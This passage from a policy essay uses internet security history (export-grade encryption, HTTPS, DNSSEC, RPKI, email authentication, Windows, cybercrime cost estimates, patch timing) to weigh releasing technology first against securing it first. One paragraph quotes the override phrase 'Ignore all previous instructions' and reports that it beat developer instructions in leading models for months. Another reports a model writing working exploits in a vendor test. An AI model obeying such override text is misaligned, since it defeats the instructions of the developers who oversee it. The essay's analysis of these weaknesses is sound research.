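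Netscape therefore maintained two versions of its browser, one with strong encryption and one with weak encryption. Americans had to confirm their location to download the strong version, and many ended up with the weak one. This complicates Thierer's picture of the 1990s as a time of innovation without permission, because a company needed permission to sell a secure browser abroad.

The government loosened the rules in 1996 and lifted most of the limits on ordinary commercial products in 2000, but much software kept the weak options. Bucknall and colleagues warn that continued support for old protocol versions can give attackers new ways in, as happened with export-grade encryption. In 2015 researchers described an attack called FREAK, in which someone positioned between a browser and a website altered their opening messages so that the connection used an export-grade key, which rented computers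 could break in a few hours. The attack put even people who had never bought a weakened product at risk.

Customer choice alone does not explain the missing encryption of the 1990s, because export controls limited its use. The controls are also a reason not to assume that a government with power over a release will use it to make the product safer. But they explain only part of the gap. Americans could legally use strong encryption within the United States while the controls were in force, and most websites did not encrypt ordinary pages until many years after 2000.

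### Market failure or missing requirement

A supporter of deploy-first could conclude that products built for security first lose in the market. The decisions at Digital and IBM fit that conclusion, as does the history of Fortezza, an encryption card that the NSA promoted as a way to strengthen commercial products. According to *NetTop 8 Years Later*, a retrospective on an NSA project, the card lost to competitors because it was more expensive and less convenient, and the government market was far too small to influence successful vendors. Lipner reaches the same conclusion about the Orange Book.

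The Orange Book products, though, were expensive, and they were designed to keep Top Secret files from colleagues with lower clearances, a problem most buyers did not have. Their failure is little evidence that buyers would have rejected cheap protection against attacks that did threaten them. Buyers who cannot judge a product's security rarely pay extra for it, but a buyer in 1988 would hardly have refused a mail program because its debugging option was off.

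Supporters of safeguards-first could argue, with some justification, that the secure systems lost because nobody required them. The government graded high-security systems but didn't make most agencies buy them, and when it did require C2, vendors complied. But the C2 software still didn't resist attack, and OSI failed even though the government required it too. No government required every vendor to earn a high grade, so nobody knows whether a broad requirement would have worked. It would probably have needed a better test than the Orange Book, and one that vendors could pass without years of delay. Newer product security rules come closer to a broad requirement for basic protections.

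### Whether a secure early internet was achievable

In the 1970s, computers were too slow to encrypt everything they sent, and nobody published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key until 1976. A Defense Department task force had concluded that no existing system could safely hold classified files while serving users without clearances. Vinton Cerf has said that he worked with the NSA on a secure version of the internet's protocols in the 1970s but could not share it with his colleagues because it was classified.

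The Defense Department's plans for its own packet network, Autodin II, are the closest thing to a direct test. Two teams competed for the contract in 1976. One essentially proposed adding encryption to a network like ARPANET, and the other proposed a security kernel with formal verification. The department chose the kernel. The project fell two and a half years behind schedule, partly because the department had never properly defined its requirements, and in 1982 the department cancelled it and revived the encryption plan. Even a customer that wanted the most ambitious kind of security and was paying for it could not get it, but the department considered a more modest kind practical.

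ARPA might have imposed something similar on the internet when it required TCP/IP in 1983. But encrypting the internet would have needed the NSA's cooperation, and export rules would have applied to the foreign sites already connected. Universities would also have had to accept slower machines and more administration in return for protection against attacks that hardly anyone had yet seen.

Berkeley's programmers could have made smaller improvements without the NSA or new research. They could have shipped sendmail with its debugging option off, and they could have made connection numbers hard to guess, which would have blocked most attempts to impersonate a trusted host. Neither change would have slowed the internet's growth.

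## How long the internet's security repairs took

The case for deploying first depends on security arriving later. On the internet it often did, but the delay varied with the repair and with how one measures it. Four security repairs to the internet's shared protocols are old enough to measure: encryption of web traffic, signatures on domain names, signatures on routes, and checks on who sent an email. In each case, engineers had a working fix years before it protected most people.

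### Encrypting the web

HTTPS is the encrypted version of HTTP, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. It stops anyone between the browser and the website from reading or altering a page, and it relies on the X.509 certificates that came out of the OSI work. Netscape introduced it in 1994, and a published standard followed in 2000. Bucknall and colleagues note that for years sites used it mainly for payments, because the card industry required it there. This supports the deploy-first side, since the traffic that most needed protection got it early, although other pages took much longer.

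On 4 November 2016 Google's Chromium Blog (2016) announced that desktop Chrome users loaded more than half of their pages over HTTPS. Three months later, *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that only 40 percent of roughly the million most popular sites offered HTTPS, and only 10 percent sent visitors to it by default. Both figures can be right because a few sites receive most of the visits, and 87 percent of the top hundred sites offered HTTPS.

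Even the encrypted share of page loads depends on how people browse. Felt and colleagues imagine two people who use the same encrypted search engine and read the same nine unencrypted results. One opens each result in a new tab, so 10 percent of her page loads are encrypted. The other goes back to the search page after each one, so half of his are. Measured by bytes, HTTPS was still only about 40 percent of web traffic at one network link in Japan in early 2017.

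The later figures also differ. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that encrypted page loads in Chrome rose from 30–45 percent in 2015 to 95–99 percent around 2020 and have hardly moved since. ISRG (2025), the nonprofit behind the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, uses Firefox data, which show a rise from below 30 percent to around 80 percent worldwide, also followed by a plateau, with the United States close to 95 percent. (Its annual report for the same year gives 39 percent as the starting point.) The two browsers have different users and different ways of collecting data. In 2017 only 0.7 percent of people using the ordinary version of Firefox had agreed to share any data, whereas Chrome collected it unless users opted out.

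### What moved HTTPS

Website owners had to buy a certificate from a company that browsers trusted. In 2015, the five largest sellers charged an average of $178 a year per site, according to *Let's Encrypt*, a paper by Aas, Barnes and colleagues, who built the service of the same name. Administrators often needed over an hour to install a certificate and had to do it again every year or so. About a fifth of certificates expired before anyone renewed them. Owners bore the expense and work, while most of the benefit went to visitors who rarely knew they were at risk.

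Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015, offering free certificates through an automated process. Software on the website's server requests a certificate, proves that it controls the domain, installs the certificate and later renews it. An established certificate company, IdenTrust, vouched for the new service, so existing browsers accepted its certificates from the start.

Aas and colleagues followed 141,000 sites that stayed among the million most popular. The number without encryption fell from about 62,000 in September 2015 to 20,000 in January 2019, while the number using Let's Encrypt rose from zero to 30,000. Let's Encrypt did less for popular sites than this rise suggests, because three-quarters of the long-popular sites using it had previously held a certificate from another company. It had a larger effect on small sites, most of which were new to HTTPS.

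Two other measures put pressure on websites to adopt HTTPS at about the same time. The US government told federal agencies to support HTTPS on all their websites by the end of 2016, and in early 2017 Chrome and Firefox began warning people about to type a password or card number into an unencrypted page. Bucknall and colleagues credit all three measures. The data don't show how much each one contributed, and encrypted browsing in Chrome was already growing in 2014, before any of them. Felt and colleagues think large sites were responding to public demand and to new browser features that worked only over HTTPS.

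All three measures let a few organizations act on behalf of many others. A browser maker can change what hundreds of millions of people see. One hosting company, Unified Layer, ran nearly 34 million of the sites with Let's Encrypt certificates, or 27 percent of those that Aas and colleagues could reach. Most of its customers never had to think about encryption.

The last few percent of web visits have been slow to move to HTTPS. Thompson and colleagues say that for many of the organizations responsible for these visits, switching isn't especially hard but "simply has not received attention". Google therefore planned for Chrome to ask users' permission before opening any public site without HTTPS, starting in October 2026, 32 years after Netscape introduced the protocol.

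### Names, routes and email senders

The domain name system turns a name such as example.org into a computer's numerical address. An attacker who forges the answer can send people to the wrong machine. DNSSEC, standardized in 2005, adds signatures that expose forgeries. It protects a user only if the name's owner has signed the name and the user's resolver, the server that looks up names for them, checks the signature.

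Published figures for DNSSEC range from below 1 percent to over a third because some count signing and others count checking. APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, gives 36 percent for checking and 7 percent for signing in 2025 in *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026). The checking figure counts users whose resolvers validate signatures, as Huston explains in *Some DNSSEC Measurements* (2025). Whisper Security's *State of DNSSEC* finds signatures on 4.7 percent of 209 million names in generic domains such as .com. At Cloudflare's public resolver, 10.36 percent of lookups in September 2026 were for signed names, but only 0.54 percent were validated end to end, according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026). CircleID suggests that DNSSEC is still harder to switch on and keep running than it should be,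 though APNIC thinks the tools have greatly improved.

Validation, the checking half, can spread very quickly when one company controls it. SIDN's *Half of all Dutch internet users now have DNSSEC-validating resolvers* reports that 30 to 40 percent of the country's internet users gained validation at once when the Dutch provider KPN switched it on for its customers. Signing can't be switched on this way because each domain owner, or a company acting for the owner, has to do it.

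Routing has a similar weakness. The networks that make up the internet announce to one another which addresses they can deliver to, and the original protocol, BGP, accepts these announcements without checking them, so a network can attract traffic meant for another. Under RPKI, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that conflict with it. Engineers published the design in 2012. In early 2026, signed statements confirmed 60.3 percent of routes worldwide, about six points more than a year before, according to APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026). At that pace, the share would have passed half around 2024. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* gives a higher figure, but it comes from a vendor and counts every route covered by a signed statement, which can include routes that fail the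 check.

Counting the statements exaggerates progress. Their number rose 23 percent in 2025, while the number of distinct addresses they covered in the older and still common IPv4 format rose 10 percent, according to APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026). RPKI also checks only where a route starts, so an attacker can get past it by forging the rest of the path. A newer kind of record guards against this, but only 556 networks had published one by the end of 2025.

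Email senders fill in their own "From" address, much as machines fill in their own address on a packet. Three additions to email are meant to prevent forged addresses. SPF, published in 2006, lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail. DKIM, from 2007, adds a signature to each message. DMARC, from 2012, ties these checks to the address the reader sees and lets the owner tell receivers what to do with messages that fail.

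Google reported by 2013 that 91 percent of the legitimate mail reaching Gmail came from senders who used SPF or DKIM. Most mail comes from large senders, so a modest number of them could account for that figure. DMARC adoption has been slower. In 2025 EasyDMARC, a company that sells DMARC services, found records for just under half of 1.8 million leading email domains. Fewer than one in ten of all the domains had a policy asking receivers to reject failing messages. Some of the recent growth followed Google and Yahoo's enforcement, starting in 2024, of a rule that anyone sending them bulk mail must have a DMARC record.

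| Repair, and what the figure counts | Working fix | Half adoption | Years from fix to half | Latest figure | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS, pages loaded | 1994 | 2016, on desktop | 22 | 95–99%, 2025 | Chrome users (Thompson and colleagues) |
| HTTPS, websites offering it | 1994 | After February 2017 | Over 22 | Roughly 90% of sites, 2026 | Website counts (TechnologyChecker) |
| DNSSEC, names signed | 2005 | Not reached | 21 so far | 7%, 2025 | APNIC |
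| DNSSEC, users whose resolver checks | 2005 | Not reached | 21 so far | 36%, 2025 | APNIC |
| RPKI, routes confirmed | 2012 | About 2024 | About 12 | 60.3%, 2026 | APNIC |
| SPF or DKIM, messages | 2006–07 | By 2013 | 7 or fewer | 91%, 2013 | Legitimate mail to Gmail (Google) |
| DMARC, domains | 2012 | Not reached by 2025 | Over 13 | Just under half, 2025 | 1.8 million domains (EasyDMARC) |

The starting dates are debatable too. Counting from 2000, when the HTTPS standard was published, would cut the time for HTTPS to 16 years. DNSSEC was of limited use until 2010, when the operators of the top level of the name system signed that level. Counting from then, DNSSEC has gone 16 years without reaching half.

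### Microsoft's repair of Windows

Microsoft could act without waiting for anyone else. In January 2002, after the Code Red and Nimda worms spread through its products, Bill Gates told employees to put security ahead of new features, a policy he called Trustworthy Computing. The company soon stopped most new work on Windows for about two months while about 8,500 people took security training and searched existing code for flaws.

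The first results were mixed. Windows Server 2003 had just been through that review, but it still contained the vulnerability behind Blaster. In August 2004, a large update to Windows XP switched on a firewall by default, which blocked the kind of unrequested connection that Blaster relied on. That year Microsoft also began requiring security reviews when building its software, under a process that Lipner, who wrote the history of the Orange Book, helped create. Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007, was the first desktop version developed fully under that process.

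Microsoft counted 66 vulnerabilities disclosed in Vista's first year, against 119 in XP's, a fall of 45 percent. Microsoft had an interest in the result, and the count also depends on how hard people look for flaws. Vista had far fewer users in its first year than XP later did, so attackers had less reason to study it. Better evidence that Vista was more secure comes from the flaw that the Conficker worm used in 2008 to infect millions of machines. Vista had the same flaw, but an attacker had to log in before exploiting it, so Microsoft rated it less severe than on XP. The repair didn't end worms, however, and in 2017 WannaCry spread mostly through Windows 7, a later version than Vista, two months after Microsoft had released a patch.

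Microsoft controlled the repair but not when people adopted it. XP remained the most widely used version of Windows until about 2011, so many customers did not have the redesigned system until nine years or more after Gates's memo.

### One party or many

These cases suggest that a repair takes years when one organization controls it and decades when many independent parties have to act. Microsoft shipped its first big improvement in two and a half years and a redesigned system in five. HTTPS took 22 years to cover half of page loads, and DNSSEC is still nowhere near that level of coverage.

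The evidence for this is thin. It comes from one company and four protocols, and the protocols are well known partly because they were slow. RPKI needed thousands of networks to adopt it and took about 12 years, not decades. SPF and DKIM covered most mail within seven years. If the Windows repair is dated by when machines received it, not when Microsoft shipped it, the gap in repair time between Microsoft and RPKI nearly disappears. The repairs also differed in difficulty and in how much damage attackers were doing before they were finished.

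Whether the first party to act benefits right away may matter more than how many parties must act. Aas and colleagues compare Let's Encrypt with DANE, an earlier way for websites to prove their identity without buying a certificate. Engineers published DANE in 2012, but it needed both DNSSEC and changes to browsers. Browser makers and website owners each had no reason to adopt it until the other group did, so almost nobody did. Let's Encrypt also depended on millions of website owners, but each of them could switch alone and benefit that day. This is only one pair of cases, but it is a closer comparison than the one between Windows and DNSSEC.

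Protocols that connect AI agents to outside tools resemble HTTPS in that many companies have to adopt a repair. A hosted model is more like Windows, and easier to fix. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless compares safety training with internet routing, because in both cases engineers add protection to a system built without it and leave gaps. The paper reports that for 22 months from September 2022, a user could override the instructions that developers had given OpenAI's leading models by typing "Ignore all previous instructions". OpenAI then tried training the models to rank developers' instructions above users', but people still found ways around that. HTTPS was a working fix that people took two decades to adopt, whereas OpenAI alone controlled its models and could have given every user a fix at once, but did not have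 a complete one.

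## What internet insecurity costs, and how far the estimates can be trusted

HTTPS took 22 years to cover half of the pages that desktop Chrome users loaded, and criminals stole money online throughout that time. The larger the losses were compared with the benefits of early release, the more the internet's history favors safeguards first over deploying first. Estimates of the yearly cost to the United States range from about $20 billion to $770 billion, and much of the gap comes from differences in what they counted and how.

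### What victims report

The simplest way to estimate the cost is to add up the losses that victims report. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). Ten years earlier it received 288,000 complaints, according to ASIS International's *Half of 2025 U.S. Fraud Losses Were Linked to Cryptocurrency Scams*. Some of that growth may be due to more people knowing where to complain, rather than more crime.

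The total leaves out victims who don't file a complaint, and much of what companies lose. Security Point Break (2026) reports that the center received over 3,600 complaints about ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Reported losses were $32.3 million, or about $9,000 per complaint. The FBI warns that many victims leave out downtime, lost business and repairs. These are probably most of the cost for a company that can't use its computers.

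The total also includes losses that better security might not have prevented. Fraud accounts for $17.7 billion of it, almost 85 percent, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). That covers fake investments, romance scams, and emails from criminals posing as suppliers or executives to get a payment. Reliable checks on email senders would stop some of those emails. But encryption does not stop a criminal from persuading someone to invest in a fake cryptocurrency fund, and over half of all the losses involved cryptocurrency.

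In the same report, the FBI counted AI-related complaints for the first time and found 22,364, with losses of almost $893 million. Some of these victims would probably have fallen for a similar scam without AI, and other victims may not have known that a scammer used it. The figures therefore don't measure AI's marginal risk, the test that Casado and Bommasani et al. both want governments to apply.

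### Scaling up a survey

Surveys can reach victims who never complain. Researchers ask a sample of people what they lost, calculate the average and multiply it by the population. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, the Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley (2016) explain why the results are so unreliable.

Suppose 999 of the 1,000 adults in a survey lost nothing and one claims to have lost $50,000. The average loss is $50, which comes to $10 billion across 200 million American adults. Every dollar a respondent claims adds $200,000 to the national estimate, and usually nobody checks the claim. If this respondent really lost $5,000 and someone typed an extra zero, the estimate is $9 billion too high.

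Mistakes in survey respondents' reports of their losses do not cancel out, because a reported loss cannot be below zero. A respondent who forgets a $500 loss lowers the total by $500, while one who exaggerates or invents a loss can raise it by any amount.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) surveyed 4,917 people about identity theft in 2006 and found about 180 victims. It threw out two other answers, one of them apparently a claim of $999,999 for stolen intellectual property. Including those two answers would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate of $15.6 billion, bringing it to about $53 billion. The FTC's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion. Losses from identity theft may have fallen by two-thirds and then more than tripled, but a few large unchecked answers in 2004 and 2008 would produce the same pattern.

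A bigger sample helps less than one might expect, because few respondents are victims. Florêncio and Herley calculate that one survey of 4,000 people based its phishing estimate on about three victims. Victims may also be more willing to answer a survey about crime. If they are five times as likely to respond, the survey will find about five times as many victims as it should.

Florêncio and Herley suggest comparing the average loss with the median, the loss of the person in the middle. For the wealth of American households, which is very unequal, the average is about four times the median. They argue that when the ratio is higher, a reliable estimate would need an impossibly large sample. They conclude that the cybercrime surveys they examined deserve "no faith whatever". That may be too harsh on a large survey that checks its biggest answers and publishes its median, but most of the surveys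 they examined gave only an average or a total.

### Where "0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP" comes from

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues write that "losses to consumers" amount to an estimated 0.9 to 4.1 percent of US gross domestic product every year. They cite a NIST notice that summarizes *Cybercrime Losses* (Thomas, 2020), a study by one of the agency's economists. The study estimates losses in 2016 at $167.9 billion to $770.0 billion.

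These are losses to businesses, not consumers. Thomas says in a footnote that he studied crimes against companies rather than individuals, and NIST's notice describes the figures as businesses' own estimates. The preceding sentence in the California report is also wrong. It says that the missed opportunity to secure the internet costs the country "millions of dollars annually", which is probably a slip, since Thomas's lowest figure is about $168 billion.

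Thomas also did not try to measure the cost of the missed opportunity. He counted any crime in which the criminal used a computer against a company, including embezzlement by the company's own employees, which a better network protocol would not have prevented.

His data came from a survey about 2005 by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which sent questionnaires to 35,596 businesses. Of these, 8,079 replied, and together they reported losses of $867 million. Thomas then worked roughly as follows:

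1. For a high estimate, he divided the losses by the 8,079 businesses that replied, which gives about $107,000 each. He did this separately for four groups of industries, applied the averages to the 5.6 million US companies of 2016 and adjusted for inflation. The result was about $746 billion.
2. For a low estimate, he assumed that the 27,517 businesses that had not replied lost nothing. The average fell to about $24,000, and the total to about $169 billion.
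3. He then ran a simulation that varied the number of companies, the inflation adjustment, the industry groupings and the number of businesses in the average. The lowest result was $167.9 billion and the highest was $770.0 billion. Ninety percent of the results were below $473 billion.

The 4.1 percent is therefore the highest result of a simulation. Thomas says losses would approach that figure if the businesses that replied to the survey were typical, but they probably weren't. The Bureau of Justice Statistics reported that larger businesses replied more often, and that the 23 percent response rate was "not sufficient to support national or industry-level estimates". Thomas used the survey for a national estimate anyway, because he could find no larger one that disclosed its methods.

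Thomas considers the low end almost certainly too low because it rests on an unrealistic assumption about the businesses that did not reply. But even the low end could be too high. It implies that the average American company lost $30,000 in 2016, which seems high given that about 2.7 million companies had fewer than five employees. Thomas sorted companies by industry and not by size, so large companies could have inflated the estimate if they made up a bigger share of the survey's mailing list than of the economy.

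The median loss in the survey was $6,000, so the average was about 18 times the median, far above the ratio at which Florêncio and Herley stop trusting a survey. Thomas also scaled up the median and got $41.5 billion. That underestimates the total, because the median barely reflects the few companies with enormous losses, but it shows how much of his range depends on them.

Thomas thinks the true cost may be higher than people generally believe, for two reasons. The survey dates from 2005, and the digital economy grew by 129 percent between then and 2016. Also, when a few victims suffer most of the damage, a modest sample will usually miss them, making the estimate too low. Florêncio and Herley worry more about exaggerated answers, which push the estimate up. Both missed victims and exaggerated answers are real problems, and the survey can't show which had the larger effect.

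### Share prices after a breach

Another method estimates the cost from stock prices. When investors learn that hackers have broken into a company, they may sell its shares because they expect it to lose money. An economist can compare the share price with the price predicted from the movement of the whole market, and treat the shortfall as the cost investors expect.

The White House Council of Economic Advisers published a study of this kind in 2018. According to Thomas, it covered 186 companies whose breaches or attacks had appeared in the news. Their market value fell by about 0.8 percent in the following seven days, and the average loss was $498 million. A 0.8 percent fall equals $498 million only for a company worth about $62 billion, so very large companies dominate the average.

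This method doesn't depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but it works only for companies with traded shares and for attacks that become public. It also measures only the losses shareholders expect, which leaves out harm to customers that the company never has to pay for.

The council also estimated that malicious cyber activity cost the whole US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. Thomas found little explanation of how the council reached that total, and the council itself complained about the lack of data.

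### Counting crime by crime

In 2012, Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, and his colleagues published a study that examined cybercrime one type at a time instead of giving a single total. They separated the criminals' income, the victims' losses, indirect costs such as lost trust in online shopping, and spending on defense. These amounts can differ enormously. For example, a spammer may earn very little while millions of people pay for filters that block the messages. *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study.

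Clayton (2020), who co-wrote the study, gave the 2012 results as yearly costs per person. Tax and welfare fraud cost hundreds of dollars, fraud that had moved online, such as bank fraud, cost tens of dollars, and cybercrime in the narrow sense cost about ten cents. Defense cost about $100. At that rate, a population the size of the United States would spend over $30 billion a year on defense, more than the total losses in the FBI's latest count, which excludes defense spending. Clayton says the 2019 study reached much the same result, though that study's abstract puts the cost of defending against the platforms that criminals use only in the tens of dollars. The individual figures are rough, and good data on each kind of cost remain scarce.

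Anderson and colleagues concluded that countries should spend less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on response, above all on prosecuting the people who run the systems other criminals use. Schneier (2019), in *The Cost of Cybercrime*, reproduces this advice. FBI figures give it some support. In 2025 the bureau's recovery team froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that thieves had tried to take in the cases it handled. Anderson and colleagues were advising people who buy protection for technology already in use, and they did not compare that spending with the cost of building safer products in the first place. Supporters of deploy-first might welcome the advice because it favors dealing with harm after it appears, but it does not show that deploying first costs less.

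They also found that about half of all property crime was online by 2019, and argued that crime had been moving online over the previous decade, when many policymakers thought it was falling. Some of today's online victims would therefore otherwise have lost money to offline thieves. Card fraud had increased, but more slowly than card sales, so total losses can rise while the risk per purchase falls.

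### The estimates side by side

The most widely quoted figures come from reports by McAfee, a company that sells security software, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. When Thomas searched Google for "economic impact of cybercrime" in January 2020, their 2018 report filled the first page of results. The two organizations collected public figures on national losses and interviewed some officials, but said little about how they combined the material. Their 2013 range for the United States was $20 billion to $140 billion, according to Quartz's *Cybercrime costs the US $20 billion each year*. Thomas points out that the upper limit rested on the assumption that cybercrime costs no more than car crashes, petty theft or drugs. That may be true, but the estimate can't be used as evidence for it, because it was assumed from the start.

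McAfee's 2020 report *The Hidden Costs of Cybercrime* put worldwide losses at about $945 billion, plus over $145 billion of spending on security. Dark Reading's *Massive Changes to Tech and Platforms, But Cybercrime?* mentions another firm's forecast of $6 trillion a year by 2021, more than six times McAfee's figure for losses.

| Source | Year | What it covers | Yearly cost | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
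| FBI, from FOX 7 Austin | 2025 | US victims who complained | $20.9 billion | Reported losses added up |
| FTC, from Florêncio and Herley | 2006 | US identity theft | $15.6 billion | Survey of 4,917 people, scaled up |
| Thomas | 2016 | Crimes against US companies | $167.9–770.0 billion | 2005 business survey, scaled up |
| Council of Economic Advisers, from Thomas | 2016 | US economy | $57–109 billion | Only partly explained; includes a share-price study |
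| CSIS and McAfee, from Thomas | 2013 | United States | $107.4 billion | Public figures, combined |
| CSIS and McAfee, from Thomas | 2017 | North America | $140–175 billion | Public figures, combined |
| McAfee | 2020 | World | $945 billion, plus $145 billion for defense | Public figures and interviews |
| Anderson and colleagues, from Clayton | 2012 | One person | 10 cents for narrow cybercrime, tens of dollars for fraud that moved online, about $100 for defense | Crime by crime |

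The two estimates for 2016 don't overlap, though the White House economists and Thomas both worked for the US government. Thomas's range is higher even though he counted only crimes against companies. The FBI's figure is the newest and the easiest to interpret, but it counts complaints, so it can't show which of the others is closer to the truth.

### Compared with what?

Even a perfect total would not settle the argument over releasing the internet first. The relevant sum is roughly:

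**Net cost of releasing first = (costs on the actual internet − costs on a more secure internet) − benefits lost if the more secure internet had arrived later or grown more slowly**

"Costs" here means both losses and defense spending. Each estimate in the table covers some part of the first term, and none covers either of the other two.

A secure internet would have had costs too. Con artists and dishonest employees would still have caused losses, and someone would have had to pay for the protections. Nobody has separated the losses caused by early design choices from the rest.

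The third term could be as large as the losses. Thomas reports that the US digital economy was worth $1.4 trillion in 2017 and had grown by 9.9 percent a year, after inflation, since 1997. If security requirements had set its growth back by one year, it would have been about $125 billion smaller in 2017. That is more than the White House economists' highest estimate of the damage in 2016, and less than Thomas's lowest. Even if the requirements had prevented every loss, the delay would have cost more than it saved by the first of these government estimates, and less by the second.

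This calculation is only an illustration. A year's lag would have cost less than $125 billion, because the workers and money in the digital economy would have produced something else in the meantime. A more secure internet might have grown faster, because some people avoided online shopping for fear of fraud. A nearly free protection, such as shipping sendmail with its debugging option off, would have been worth having whether online crime costs $20 billion a year or $770 billion. The missing comparison matters far more for an ambitious requirement, such as encrypting all traffic from the start, which might have prevented much more damage but could have delayed the network by years.

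## Learning from attacks: evidence on flaws, patches and exploits

Deploy-first relies on attacks to reveal flaws to defenders, and on people fixing those flaws and installing the fixes before attackers do much damage. Researchers have measured several steps of this process since the early 2000s. In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites, tested all of the steps at once.

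### One cycle, from discovery to installation

A cycle starts when someone finds a flaw. A researcher who finds one normally reports it privately to the people who maintain the software. The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays developers to work on the PHP language, advises maintainers at this stage, "Don't panic, don't go public" (*A guide for PHP project maintainers*, 2026). The maintainers try to reproduce the flaw, write a patch and agree on a release date with the researcher.

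Until that date, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret under an embargo. Companies that package the software for others often receive the patch during the embargo so they can have updates ready when it ends. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, an article from a company that sells security services, points out that embargoes are not legally binding and work because the participants want them to.

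On the agreed date the maintainers release the patch and disclose the flaw, usually under a number in a public catalogue called CVE. Users learn that they need to update, but attackers also learn that the flaw exists and can compare the old and new versions to see what changed. The time to exploit is the interval between the disclosure or patch and the first known use of the flaw in an attack. It is negative when the attack comes first. Users who install the patch before an attacker reaches them lose only the time spent updating, and everyone else depends on luck or other defenses.

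### Whether old code grows safer

If each cycle removes a flaw and programmers add few new ones, software should become safer with age. Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tested this in *Milk or Wine* (2006) on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are unusually careful about security. They traced each vulnerability reported over seven and a half years and fifteen releases to the release that introduced it, and found that 62 percent were already in the code when the study period began.

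Reports of these old flaws became less frequent over the years, which is good evidence that the old code was improving. But the improvement was slow. The median old flaw went unreported for at least 2.6 years after the study period began, and the true figure is probably higher because Ozment and Schechter could count only flaws that somebody had found. As with Vista, fewer reports can also mean that fewer people were looking. OpenBSD is also a favorable case, because most software gets less care.

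In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Sandy Clark and colleagues studied several hundred releases of operating systems, servers and applications. They compared the time from release to the first reported vulnerability with the time from the first to the second. In 62 percent of releases the first took longer, although the easiest flaws might be expected to turn up first. They called this quiet period before the first report a honeymoon, and concluded that its length depended mostly on how familiar people were with the software and much less on the quality of the code. Many of the flaws came from reused old code.

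The honeymoon gives developers some time to fix a new product before attackers understand it. It also makes a quiet first few months weak evidence that the product is safe, which is a problem for anyone who releases a product to learn from its use.

In both studies, the number of known flaws depended on how much effort people put into finding them. A tool that reduces the effort needed to read unfamiliar code could therefore shorten the honeymoon and uncover flaws in old code that had seemed to be getting safer.

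### How fast users patch, and how fast attackers move

Eric Rescorla's *Security Holes... Who Cares?* (2003) tracked how administrators responded to a serious flaw in OpenSSL, which many websites used to encrypt connections. OpenSSL's developers announced the flaw and a fix in July 2002. Two weeks later, more than two-thirds of the vulnerable servers he tracked were still vulnerable. Many of the remaining administrators patched only after a worm began exploiting the flaw that September.

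Popular sites can do much better at patching. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), by Zakir Durumeric and colleagues, tracked another OpenSSL flaw, which was heavily publicized. Among the million most popular websites, 3 percent of those offering HTTPS were still vulnerable almost two months after the flaw was disclosed. Most of the patching happened in the first two weeks and then nearly stopped.

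Healey says that organizations take 243 days on average to patch a vulnerability, and that the gap between disclosure and the first confirmed attack has fallen from ten months "just five years ago" to three hours now. Google's security company Mandiant also measured a fall, but from a much lower starting point. In *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), it gave an average time to exploit of 63 days for 2018–19, 32 days for 2021–22 and five days for 2023.

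The two series disagree by roughly a factor of ten about the early 2020s, so they can't be measuring the same thing. Neither shows a steady decline from the beginning, since the Sasser worm arrived 17 days after its patch in 2004. There has fairly clearly been a fall since 2018, but its size is unclear.

Time to exploit covers only the flaws that attackers are known to have used, and they never use most flaws. The figures of three hours and 243 days therefore describe how little warning defenders get in the worst cases. They don't mean that nearly every organization gets hacked through nearly every flaw.

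AI is probably one reason for the shorter warning. Healey cites a test in which Anthropic gave known vulnerabilities to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from general release. The model produced eight working exploits within a few hours, for well under $20,000. Anthropic was testing its own model, however, and an exploit that works in a laboratory may fail against real systems.

Defenders also have more to patch. The news agency AFP reported in Khaleej Times' *Websites go dark as AI exposes critical security flaws* (2026) that the number of vulnerabilities found in 2026 was on course to be about double the record set in 2025. Much of the increase comes from AI models finding flaws that already existed, so the higher count doesn't mean that software has got worse. But someone still has to check, repair and patch every real flaw.

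### The PHP emergency

PHP, a programming language dating from the early 1990s, runs on web servers and assembles pages before sending them to visitors. It is used by about 75 percent of websites where analysts can identify the programming language, according to *Government websites go dark after AI-discovered flaw sparks security scramble* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Two flaws in how PHP handled memory and errors, which together became known as PHP2Shell, had been there for more than a decade.

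According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), PHP's developers noticed signs of one of these flaws in 2024 while fixing a problem from PHP's first outside security audit in years. Someone suggested that an attacker might be able to use the flaw, but nobody found a way, and other problems looked more urgent. The team drafted several repairs. One would have broken existing software, another would have created a new way to crash servers, and a third needed changes to many extensions that other people maintained. The team worked by consensus and could not choose, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the decision process and a lack of resources.

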